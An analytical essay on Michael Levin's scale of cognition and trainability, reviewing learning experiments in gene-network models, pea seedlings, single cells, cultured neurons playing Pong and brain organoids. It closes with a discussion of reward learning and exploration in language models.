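Levin argues that no sharp line separates true cognition from "just physics". Evolution never produced a creature with real preferences whose parents had none, and no embryo acquires them suddenly. Engineers can also build intermediate cases. One extreme is a person with brain electrodes that control a robotic device, and the other is a robot with a few cultured human brain cells. Levin imagines every proportion of living and artificial parts in between, and argues that no percentage could mark the point where real cognition begins.

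This is a good argument against a sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that the differences are only a matter of degree. In Turing's example of the atomic pile, size varies smoothly, yet the pile behaves differently above a critical size. Levin's four points also seem to depend on different abilities. Resetting a goal requires a stored target, training requires a way for results to change later behaviour, and argument requires an understanding of reasons. One speaker in *A discussion between John Vervaeke, Gregg Henriques, Justin McSweeny and Mike Levin* also describes qualitative shifts when life, animal minds and human culture emerge.

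Systems can fall between the points on Levin's scale. Some heating controllers learn a household's routine from how often people adjust the dial, and a dog can obey spoken commands without following an argument. But these intermediate cases don't mean that every system can be ranked on a single scale, because a system could have one of these abilities without the others.

Levin accepts part of this criticism. The axis isn't meant as a ladder of evolutionary progress, and evolution can move in any direction among the possibilities. Levin also describes the degree of cognition as shorthand for a set of capacities, not a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also argue against a linear model of intelligence for AI.

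A position on the axis describes a system together with the behaviour that someone wants to change, so the same person can occupy several positions. Aspirin lowers the body's temperature setpoint during a fever, but no argument will. A bonus may persuade someone to work on Sunday, and a good reason may persuade them to change careers.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Agency*, a series of forum posts, offers a different set of steps under the title "Gradations of Agency". They rank methods of choosing actions by what they draw on:

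1. What worked for the system's ancestors, as with an inborn tendency to swim towards warmth.
2. What brought reward in the system's own past.
3. What worked for others in similar situations.
4. What works when the system imagines the results of different plans.
5. Ways of thinking that experience has shown to work.
6. Ways of thinking learned by imitation or by imagining how well they would work.

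Learning from reward is the second level of Kokotajlo's list, so the list divides up much of what Levin places between the animal and the person. A rat that learns only from its own rewards and an ape that copies others can both be trained, but they are on different levels of the list. The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. Kokotajlo did not claim that this division was the best one, and later agreed that imitation and imagination should be separate levels at the top.

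### The system or the person trying to control it

Levin admits that any estimate of a system's intelligence reflects the observer as much as the system. A dog may seem untrainable to someone who has never trained one. Similarly, biologists have usually assumed that they can change a network of interacting genes only by altering the genes or the links between them. Computer models now suggest that some of these networks can learn from repeated stimulation. If so, their estimated place on the axis changes even without any change in the networks themselves.

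Defining a system's position on the scale by the best method of influencing it available to any possible observer would make the position a fact about the system. Experiments could then show that a system is at least as persuadable as an animal, for example, but could never rule out that it is more persuadable. Macphail raised the same problem about animals that fail to learn a task.

The test still depends on technology. If someone invented a cheap helmet that precisely controlled a pigeon's neurons, rewiring the pigeon would take less effort than training it, and the pigeon would move towards the clock's end of the axis without having changed. Testers could avoid this by recording every method that works and how much effort it takes. The helmet would reduce the effort recorded for rewiring, but the record would still show that the pigeon can learn from reward.

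Levin (2022) says that treating a system as an agent can improve control by recognising its "true features", but Levin and Resnik describe the detection of agency as "observer-dependent (not objective)". Seifert and colleagues go further and call goals "interpretation frames assigned by observers". These statements are compatible if real features of a system make some interpretations more useful than others. But then the axis measures how well a method suits a system, and only indirectly how intelligent the system is.

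### Solving problems without a trainer

A system that is easier to persuade is not necessarily more intelligent. A chess program with fixed code can solve hard problems without responding to rewards, and a gullible person is easier to persuade than a stubborn genius.

Levin separately defines intelligence as how well a system finds its way to desirable states without getting stuck. In one illustration, a dog sees food behind a fence and has to walk around the fence to reach it, which at first takes the dog further from the food. A less capable animal would keep pushing against the fence.

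Levin applies this definition to more than movement. Barium blocks channels that cells use to control their electrical state, and it makes the heads of planarian flatworms disintegrate. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, although planarians never encounter it in the wild. Levin describes their cells as searching a "space" of possible gene activity for a combination that works, though no experimenter rewards the cells for finding it.

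A third measure is the size of the goals a system can pursue, in space and time. A bacterium responds to its immediate surroundings. A rat can plan a little further ahead, but Levin says it can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months. People can work for outcomes they won't live to see. A system could pursue large goals and still be hard to influence.

Seifert and colleagues connect Levin's framework to reinforcement learning by treating the achievement of a goal as a reward. The system gets 0 until it reaches its goal and 1 when it does. An observer can call any goal a reward and score how often a system reaches it, whether or not the system is trainable. Even a thermostat collects rewards on this definition, although on Levin's axis it is a system that nobody can change by rewarding it.

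### Measuring how much searching a system avoids

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a numerical measure of problem-solving that involves no trainer. They compare the cost of reaching a goal by blind, random search with the cost to the system being studied:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here, τ_blind is the expected amount of a resource that random search uses to reach the goal, and τ_agent is the expected amount that the system uses. The resource can be time, energy or anything else, as long as it is the same for both. A system that does no better than chance has K = 0. Each increase of 1 in K means that the system uses a tenth as much of the resource, relative to random search.

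Their simpler example is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. An amoeba wandering at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time it would need to reach the food by dividing the square of the distance by this rate, which gives 250 to 333 minutes, or about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. An amoeba that follows the trail takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster than chance, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

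The result depends somewhat on how random wandering is modeled. Another standard formula halves the blind search time, which reduces K to between 1.88 and 2.00. Chis-Ciure and Levin reasonably regard this as a small change.

The flatworms in barium get a much higher score, about 21. About 2,700 of their gene transcripts change in activity as they adapt. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm has to find the right ten, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms adapt in 37 days, or about 3.2 million seconds.

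This score depends heavily on the assumption that the worm must find ten transcripts. If it had to find only five, the same calculation would give K of about 8.6. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million did, blind search would be about a million times faster and K would fall by 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative because the worm has far more genes than the 2,700 they considered, and they say that K is only as good as the model of random search. But because so little is known about how many combinations would work, a score of 21 is weak evidence of how intelligent the worm is.

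Scores from different problems are also hard to compare. Someone who knows the code of a three-digit lock opens it on the first try, while random guessing takes 1,000 tries on average, so K is 3. With a six-digit lock, K is 6, but the person isn't twice as intelligent. A larger problem allows a higher score, even though Chis-Ciure and Levin say that comparing a system with random search controls for the task's difficulty.

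A high K doesn't require a goal, either. A grain of sand a tenth of a millimetre wide sinks 100 micrometres through water in about a hundredth of a second. Random jostling by water molecules would take about a month to move it that far, so K is about 8, far higher than the amoeba's. An amoeba may find a way around an obstacle that would stop the sand. Chis-Ciure and Levin mention unforeseen obstacles in their definition of intelligence, but their amoeba calculation doesn't include any.

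K is still useful within one well-defined problem, because it has a meaningful zero and a difference of 1 always means a tenfold difference in the resources used. But like a reward score, it measures success rather than trainability, since an amoeba could follow every trail perfectly without learning anything.

### The dispute over cognition in cells

Levin has claimed that cognition goes "all the way down to the molecular level", as Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* puts it. Many philosophers and biologists think this uses the word too broadly.

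Fred Adams argues that researchers who speak of learning or decisions in cells and plants use these words in a looser sense. He holds that a cognitive system must represent things, represent them in a particular way, and be able to get them wrong. The second condition matters because someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Ortin writes in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that Adams compared plants to garage doors, which respond to a signal in a fixed way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply in *Are plants cognitive?* that plant behaviour resembles animal behaviour in many ways and is more flexible than Adams allows.

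Chis-Ciure and Levin answer Adams with another experiment on flatworms. Researchers briefly altered the pattern of electrical voltages across a worm's body. The worm still looked normal, with one head, but when they cut it, the middle piece grew two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin regard the altered pattern as a memory that represents a body the worm doesn't yet have. They add that such patterns can lead to errors. The altered pattern meets some of Adams's conditions better than a garage door does. But a thermostat set to 25°C in a room at 18°C also stores a temperature the room hasn't reached, so the experiment doesn't show that the worm's cells represent anything in the way a belief does.

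In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) objects to defining abilities only by what they do. Biologists treat a human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk as versions of the same trait because they share an evolutionary origin, even though they look and function very differently. Conversely, a bacterium and a person might both "make decisions" without sharing an ability in this sense. Figdor thinks defenders of cellular cognition need evidence about evolutionary history as well as similar behaviour, but doesn't conclude that cells lack cognition.

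Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which tools work on it, and that the claim should be judged by the discoveries it leads to. This is a fair defence of using behavioural experiments on cells, but it doesn't answer Figdor's question, because the same training method could work on two systems for different reasons.

Some critics object to agency more broadly. In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Gawne reject the idea that agency can't be explained by physiology, development or natural selection, calling it unsound and unsupported by current biology. The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that their target is too broad. Their objection doesn't apply to Levin and Resnik, who say that every goal-directed activity has a physical mechanism and that nothing they propose conflicts with molecular biology. DiFrisco's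 other objection, in Quanta Magazine's *Is life just different* (2026), is harder to avoid. DiFrisco says that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all living things risks suggesting that they have a hidden self-awareness.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, write that Levin often leaves it unclear whether cells really have goals or only act as if they do. They propose testing whether a biological system could have goals by moving it to a random place in its normal environment and seeing whether it can maintain itself there. Many cells, most organisms and whole bee colonies pass. Genes fail, and so do most tissues and organs, which survive only if someone connects them in the right place.

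The test is simple, but it would exclude the brain, which plainly stores goals and learns from reward. Bourrat and Barron could say that those goals belong to the whole animal, but the brain still shows that a part can be trainable without being able to survive by itself. Their warning about explanations is more useful. Saying that cells "want" to build a head is brief and may suggest an experiment, but it can also hide the details that determine whether the cells succeed.

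Levin and Resnik say that a system has a goal whenever treating it as having one lets us predict and control it well. This makes the experiments especially important, but some of the early ones are in doubt. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a review by Loy and colleagues (2021), which found that the evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms has clear limitations and that some results have not been replicated. They accept that such experiments are difficult but remain optimistic about the field.

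## Training cells, gene networks and neurons in a dish

Levin complains that researchers never try to train systems they assume can't learn. Some have now tried with pea seedlings, single cells, computer models of gene networks and neurons grown on electronic chips. Many report learning, but "learning" covers several abilities, only one of which is responding to reward.

### Three kinds of learning

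*Stentor coeruleus* is a single-celled organism that lives in ponds. It contracts when something jolts it, but stops contracting after repeated jolts. This is habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It differs from fatigue because a habituated cell can still respond to a stronger jolt. According to UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026), the cell habituates using molecular machinery like that of human neurons.

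In associative learning, an organism learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov started a metronome shortly before feeding his dogs, and they came to salivate at the sound alone. The food arrived whether or not they salivated.

An organism can also learn from the consequences of its own actions. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims that plants are conscious, gives the example of a rat that pulls a lever by accident, receives food, and after a few trials learns to pull the lever to get food.

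| Kind of learning | What the experimenter repeats | What changes | Does the outcome depend on the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A harmless stimulus | The response weakens | No |
| Association | A cue, then something important | The cue alone triggers the response | No |
| Learning from consequences | A reward or punishment after an action | The action becomes more or less frequent | Yes |

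A system shows that it can be trained by reward only when it learns from the consequences of its actions. This ability separates a dog from a thermostat on Levin's scale of how a system can be influenced.

### Conditioning a model of a gene network

The product of one gene can turn other genes up or down, and these influences form a gene regulatory network. Biologists model such a network with equations that track the amount of each product over time. To condition a model, they pick one gene as the response and a second that raises the response when stimulated, as food makes a dog salivate. A third gene, like the metronome in Pavlov's experiments, has no effect on the response at first. They stimulate the second and third genes together, and later the third alone. If the response now rises, the model has formed an association.

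A gene network can learn to respond to the metronome without any change in the connections between its genes. Suppose the network has a memory gene that switches on when food and the metronome occur together, and then keeps itself on. The response switches on if there is food, or if the metronome and the memory gene are both on.

| Step | Food | Metronome | Memory gene | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
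| Test before training | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Training | On | On | Switches on | On |
| Test after training | Off | On | Stays on | On |

A few relays are enough to build a circuit that forms one association, so this ability is weak evidence of intelligence. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes similarly simple genetic circuits for habituation and sensitization (the strengthening of a response to a stimulus).

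In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2022), Biswas, Clawson and Levin looked for several types of memory in 35 models of biological networks and 2,000 random networks of similar size and connectivity. The biological models showed more of every type except associative memory. Evolution therefore does not seem to have made these networks especially good at the type that most resembles animal training.

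Levin's group has since studied what conditioning does to the network as a whole. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) find that conditioning increases causal emergence, which measures how much the whole network influences its own future beyond what its separate parts do. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025) reports that further stimuli can erase a trained memory without changing any connections. The rise in causal emergence remains after the memory is erased, so it can't be used to measure what the network remembers. If memories in real cells can be erased the same way, doctors might restore the effect of a drug that a patient's cells have habituated to.

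Nothing in these models makes the "food" signal a reward. The response doesn't affect which stimulus comes next, and no stimulus benefits or harms the model. The experimenter simply chooses which gene represents food. The choice is better justified in an earlier model, *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013), which uses stress, such as heat or toxic chemicals, as the counterpart of pain. Stress harms real cells, and they already respond to it by changing the activity of many genes. But this is still association, because the stress doesn't depend on what the cell does.

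### Peas in a maze

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tried Pavlov's method on pea seedlings, with a fan as the signal and blue light as the reward. Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. In each training session, the fan blew for 90 minutes. The light came on 60 minutes after the fan started and stayed on for 60 minutes. For some plants, the light and fan were in the same arm of the Y, and for others they were in opposite arms. The experimenters changed which arm had the light over three days of training, so only the fan predicted where the light would appear.

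By the fourth day, the seedlings had nearly reached the fork. The experimenters left 19 of them alone, and all 19 grew into the arm where they had last had light. The other 26 got only the fan, placed to predict light in the opposite arm. Of these, 17 grew into that arm (62% of one group and 69% of the other).

If each plant had been equally likely to grow into either arm, 17 or more out of 26 would have made this choice in about 8% of experiments. The result is therefore impressive only when compared with the untouched plants. The fan clearly stopped many seedlings from growing towards the last light, but it may have simply disturbed them, without the seedlings predicting anything.

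In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and an observer who did not know how each plant had been treated. Markel compared 61 plants with 60 controls in one arrangement and 42 with 40 in the other, and found no significant difference in either (*P* = .335 and .387). About 40% of the plants had to be excluded because they grew too fast or too slowly. Surprisingly, the controls showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light.

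In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues replied that this made the replication unsuitable. Pavlov could train his dogs only because food already made them salivate. Gagliano's team suspected that stray light had reached the seedlings, because Markel had packed the mazes closely into a small cabinet.

Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, compared pictures of the two set-ups and argued that stray light was unlikely to explain the difference in results. Markel found the original control results harder to understand. Thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour of light, yet every control pea had grown toward the side lit in its last hour of light, even though the light in earlier sessions had come from the other side.

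The replication casts doubt on the method, and the original result needs independent support. But it doesn't show that peas can't learn, because, as Gagliano and colleagues correctly point out, a weak response to light makes any association hard to detect. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of plant conditioning experiments, mostly from the 1960s, that found no replications of the positive results. Even so, *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* (2024) presents the pea experiment as demonstrating associative learning.

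Light is more plausibly a reward than anything in the gene models, because plants need it and grow towards it without training. But the light came on at fixed times regardless of what the seedlings did, so even a successful replication would show associative learning rather than learning from reward.

### Bacteria on a wire

Experiments on single cells have led to similar disputes. In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. On every third trial, she coated the wire with bacteria. When she later dipped a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before training. Cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such increase.

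Donald Jensen objected that bacteria had come off the wire and stayed in the water nearby, so the cells might have gathered where the food was. Two other researchers replicated Gelber's result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the water vigorously before the test. They thought stirring had dispersed the leftover bacteria.

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, consider Gelber's experiments convincing. They argue that stirring spread food everywhere, so the wire no longer predicted it, and that animals also stop responding to a cue when it stops predicting food. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* (2021) is more sceptical, saying that many studies of learning in these cells lack proper controls. The stirring result fits both explanations, so it can't show whether the cells learned. A better test would move trained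 cells into fresh water without bacteria and then offer them a clean wire.

The bacteria were real food, so *Paramecium* already preferred them. Gershman and colleagues still classify the result as an association between the wire and the food. They also cite a 1979 experiment in which *Paramecium* learned to avoid a vibration that predicted something unpleasant. When the experimenters presented the two at unrelated times, the cells did not learn. This control was needed because repeated unpleasant events might make a cell more responsive to everything.

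*Stentor* may also learn by association. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes a 2026 experiment in which Gershman and colleagues gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After about ten pairs, the cells contracted readily at the weak tap, which suggests that they had learned to associate it with the strong one. This response later faded, which looks like habituation. The strong tap already mattered to the cells before training, because they contracted when they felt it. But contracting did not prevent the strong tap, so the experiment did not test learning from consequences either.

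### Neurons that play Pong

DishBrain comes closer to a reward experiment, because what happens to the neurons depends on what they do. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew roughly a million cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. They connected the chip to a version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in one region moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

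When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a regular burst of stimulation lasting a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

This design comes from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. According to the theory, any self-organising system acts to make its sensations more predictable. If it applies to cultured neurons, they should come to avoid activity that leads to unpredictable stimulation.

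Across 399 sessions, Kagan and colleagues compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first five minutes with the average in the next fifteen. The human and mouse cultures both improved, but three controls did not: chips with fluid and no cells, a paddle driven by random noise, and cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. The human cultures did worse than the fluid-filled chips at first but better than all the controls later. Kidney cells, which don't produce electrical signals as neurons do, did not improve either.

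A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures got the usual unpredictable stimulation. For others, all stimulation stopped for the same length of time before the ball restarted. A third group got no feedback; the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures that got unpredictable stimulation improved significantly over time, though those with silent pauses did better in the later period than those with no feedback.

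These comparisons are good evidence that feedback affected the cultures. However, the 138 sessions with human cells in the first experiment came from only 11 cultures, and the 101 with mouse cells came from nine. The published significance level for the human cells, about 4 in 10¹⁹, implies that the test treated every session as independent, though repeated sessions with one culture are weaker evidence than sessions with many. The improvement also did not clearly carry over from day to day, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

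### What made the stimulation a reward?

Levin says that reward and punishment become usable when a system has preferences, and Seifert and colleagues allow that a preference may be as simple as a thermostat's setpoint. A hungry rat prefers food, since it will run a maze or press a lever to get it, but it is much harder to say what a sheet of neurons prefers. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008), which describes earlier work on cultures that control simulated animals, counts the absence of "behavioral drives" as an advantage because it makes the system simpler. But without such drives, the experimenter has no obvious reward to use.

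Kagan and colleagues answer that the preference for predictability comes from the free energy principle and does not depend on hunger. Their experiment supports this only partly, because the signals for hits and misses also differed in length and frequency. The silent pauses are also hard for the theory to explain, since nothing is more predictable than silence. They reply that a miss still created uncertainty because the ball restarted in a random direction. They also found that the neurons' activity became more disordered after silence than after unpredictable stimulation. They call the results supportive but not conclusive. If both noise and silence can count as unpredictable, the theory needs a test that it could more easily fail.

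Kagan and colleagues also note a simpler possibility, that the regular bursts stabilise the connections that produced a hit, while the irregular stimulation disrupts the ones that produced a miss. The experimenters would then be adjusting the wiring directly whenever the paddle did what they wanted. Food also changes connections in a rat's brain, but the rat's own nervous system determines that food is worth having.

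*Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns* (2023) proposes giving neural tissue glucose or dopamine when it responds well. Cells need glucose, so calling it a reward would at least reflect a biological need. The experiment would still have to show that the tissue repeats whatever activity brings the glucose.

### The dispute over sentience

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They also use the term "synthetic biological intelligence" for the cultures' ability to organise their activity towards a goal.

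In 2023, Fuat Balcı and a large group of neuroscientists objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* that the results did not justify the words "intelligence" or "sentience". Kagan and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had defined their terms and were not claiming that the cultures were conscious. They also said that the field needed an agreed vocabulary.

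The reply shows that they weren't claiming the neurons feel anything, but their definition of sentience is too broad to be useful. A *Stentor* that habituates to taps would also meet it, because it responds to its senses through adaptive internal processes. Most readers take "sentience" to mean the capacity for feelings such as pain, which the experiment did not test. The claim of intelligence is easier to defend if it means only that the cultures got better at a task when they received feedback.

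### Organoids that balance a pole

Brain organoids are small three-dimensional clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells, with more complex connections than a flat culture. Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected mouse organoids to cart-pole, a standard test for reinforcement learning programs. The player pushes a cart left or right to keep the pole on it from falling. Electrical stimulation conveyed the pole's angle to the organoid, and the organoid's activity pushed the cart.

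*Organoid Brain-Machine-Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* (2026) describes the result as a demonstration of goal-directed learning. In most organoids, training signals chosen by a reinforcement learning program led to better balancing than random signals or none. The random signals are a useful control because they also stimulate the tissue.

The program that trained the organoid received a reward in the usual sense, but the organoid did not. The program tried different patterns of stimulation and increasingly used those that were followed by better balancing. The organoid changed, but part of the learning took place in the computer. The procedure does not require the organoid to prefer one signal to another. On Levin's scale, the program may have been searching for an effective way to rewire the tissue.

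An organoid can perform a task without having learned it. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) converted signals from a touch sensor into electrical stimulation and used the organoids' responses to identify which Braille letter the sensor had touched. The organoids received no feedback, and the paper says that its experiment did not directly test learning.

### Learning or a passing change in excitability?

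Electrical stimulation can make neurons fire more readily for a while, which might improve a score without any learning. Kagan and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the cultures' average firing rate stayed steady during play. A more active paddle doesn't explain the improvement either, since the paddle driven by random noise moved the most and did no better than the other controls.

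It is harder to rule out that the particular pattern of stimulation changed the cultures' behaviour, because cultures given different feedback also received different patterns of stimulation. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest delaying the feedback or separating it from the culture's behaviour. Four controls would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Control | Expected result if the culture learns from consequences | Expected result if stimulation only makes it more excitable |
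|---|---|---|
| Play one culture's stimulation to a second culture, whatever the second one does | Only the first improves | Both improve |
| Swap the regions that move the paddle up and down | Hits fall, then recover | Little change |
| Swap the signals for hits and misses | Misses become more common | Hits increase as before |
| Stop the feedback and test again after a rest | Some improvement may remain | Improvement fades as activity returns to normal |

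The third control would also show whether the signals work as reward and punishment, just as swapping rewards in the Two Coins Game exposes the agent that ignores money. The last control is the weakest, because a system can learn something and then forget it.

### A threshold or a scale?

Each of these experiments tests whether the trained system differed from its controls, so a positive result shows at most that the system crossed a threshold. DishBrain gives fairly good evidence that feedback can improve a culture's performance, but it is not yet clear that the culture was learning from reward. The gene network models can form associations, but the evidence for peas is too weak to say that they can.

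Some of the results come closer to placing systems on a scale. Kagan and colleagues found that human neurons slightly outperformed mouse neurons later in the game, and describe this as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. But the mouse cells came from embryos, while the human cells were grown from stem cells and took weeks longer to mature. The cultures may also have contained different mixtures of cell types. These differences confound the comparison, as differences in hunger and eyesight do in comparisons of animal species.

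*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs at Pong. The cultures improved faster than the programs when the programs got only as much practice as the cultures could get in real time. This comparison measures learning on a scale, but only for the early stage of learning one game. The programs can play Pong extremely well after much more practice, but nobody has shown that the cultures keep improving.

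The three kinds of learning can't be ranked from lowest to highest either. A Q-learning program learns from reward but does not habituate to a repeated observation that doesn't affect its reward. *Stentor* habituates, but these experiments don't show that it can learn from reward, so they give no basis for ranking either above the other.

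## Language models and game-playing agents given rewards

When organoids learned to balance a pole, the program that trained them received the rewards, not the organoids. Current AI models learn in a similar way. To score them on a reward test, a tester has to distinguish the training process, in which rewards change the model, from the finished model that people use.

### Training and the finished model

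A language model is a neural network that predicts which piece of text comes next. Its weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers first adjust the weights without rewards, by having the model predict existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model answers the same maths problem eight times, and a checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer's reward is 0.75 above the average and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below it.

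The training program changes the weights θ after each answer roughly as follows:

θ ← θ + α (R − R̄) ∇ log π(answer)

Here, R is the answer's reward, R̄ is the average reward, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The last term is the direction in which moving the weights makes that answer more probable. Correct answers therefore become more probable and wrong ones less so.

The training program uses the reward, but the model's input need not contain it. Developers usually fix the weights when training ends. Telling the finished model that an answer earned one point doesn't change its weights, so the next conversation starts from the same ones. The model is trainable by reward during training, since that is how its developers shaped it, but this doesn't settle whether the finished model is.

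### Rewards in the input

A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour, because its output depends on its input as well as its weights. In the version of the Two Coins Game where the coins favour heads but the tester rewards guessing the number of tails, the model's input at first contains only the rules. After a few rounds, the input also lists the model's guesses and the reward for each, and the most probable next guess may be 0 instead of 2. If the tester deletes the list, the model returns to its original behaviour.

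Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses its action from the current situation, and its weights change as it learns. Here the weights stay the same, and the action also depends on a growing record of earlier actions and rewards. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Laskin and others that shows this is not just memory. Networks trained on some choice problems then improved on new ones in which the opposite options were best.

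Song and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models can do the same. After the model attempts a task, the researchers add a score to its input next to the word "Reward". The model then tries again with all its earlier attempts and scores in the input. They alternately prompt it to try something unlike its earlier attempts and to make its best attempt based on which ones scored well.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had up to 50 attempts at each of 100 problems and solved 90% of them when it saw scores for its attempts. It solved 49% when it made 50 separate attempts without seeing scores, and 47% and 44% with two methods in which it criticised its own attempts in words.

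In this task, GPT-4.1 scored its own steps, rating each from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. It therefore received no outside information, and may have improved because it is better at checking a step than at finding one. Better evidence of learning comes from ScienceWorld, a set of 30 simulated science tasks in which the environment supplies the rewards. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, eventually did about 20% better with rewards in its input than with the other methods. Performance also dropped when the researchers replaced every reward with zero, as expected if the model was using the rewards.

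Another experiment resembles Turing's example of the child who has to discover a poem by guessing. The model had to write the abstract of a scientific paper published after its training ended, and its only feedback was a score for how much of the real abstract's wording it reproduced. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while the other methods soon stopped improving. A longer abstract tends to cover more of the original's words, so the result is most meaningful if the length stayed about the same. A graded score gives more information than Turing's yes-or-no signal, but learning one paragraph over 200 attempts is still slow.

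The advantage was much smaller in a model that reasons at length before answering. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B solved 80% with rewards in its input and 83% with written self-criticism, a difference of one problem in thirty.

### Choosing among options with unknown payoffs

Learning from rewards also requires trying actions whose rewards are unknown. Researchers test this with bandit tasks, named after slot machines, in which the player repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees only the reward for the one chosen.

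In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models two tasks that people had already done. In one, 45 people chose between two options for ten rounds at a time. In the other, 31 people chose among four options for 300 rounds. The average payoffs of the four options started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and slowly drifted. The models came from the ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek series, and some could produce a chain of reasoning before each choice.

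The researchers described each player by how it values an option:

value = estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty

Suppose option A has an estimated payoff of 60 with an uncertainty of 2, and option B has an estimated payoff of 58 with an uncertainty of 10. For people in the longer task, φ was about 0.9, so A is worth 61.8 and B is worth 67. Most people would therefore try B, because its payoff could be much higher than estimated. With φ at −0.2, A is worth 59.6 and B is worth 56, so the player chooses A, the more certain option.

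Reasoning raised φ to about the human level, and sometimes above it, when there were two options, but it made less difference when there were four with drifting payoffs. In the four-option task, φ rose but stayed below zero when the Gemini and DeepSeek models without built-in reasoning wrote out their reasoning before choosing. People lost less reward in this task than either the models or the standard bandit algorithms. Beating those algorithms is less surprising than it sounds, because they work best when payoffs stay the same.

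*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports a more basic failure. In each of 50 rounds, a language model had to delegate a task to one of two other agents, one of which was better. A standard algorithm that favours uncertain options mostly chose the better agent but occasionally checked the other. Over 30 runs, the language models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds and choose it nearly every time, and it was often the worse one. Averaging the runs would hide this, because a model that always picks the better agent in half of its runs and never in the other half has the same average as one that chooses at random.

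Such mistakes matter more in laboratory work. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five models choose which experiments to run in seven problems, such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. The results of all the possible experiments were already known, so the researchers could look them up. The researchers scored each model on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the best statistical method gets 1. The models beat the best statistical method on two of the problems, but no set-up matched it on average. The benefit of chemical knowledge was equivalent to about one batch of experiments, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

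Akke and colleagues also measured how much the models explored by counting how many parts of each candidate, such as the catalyst or solvent, differed from those already tested. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but their choices stayed close to candidates already in the input. When the researchers removed the record of earlier results, the models explored again. The record lets a fixed model learn, but it also seems to keep the model close to what it has already tried.

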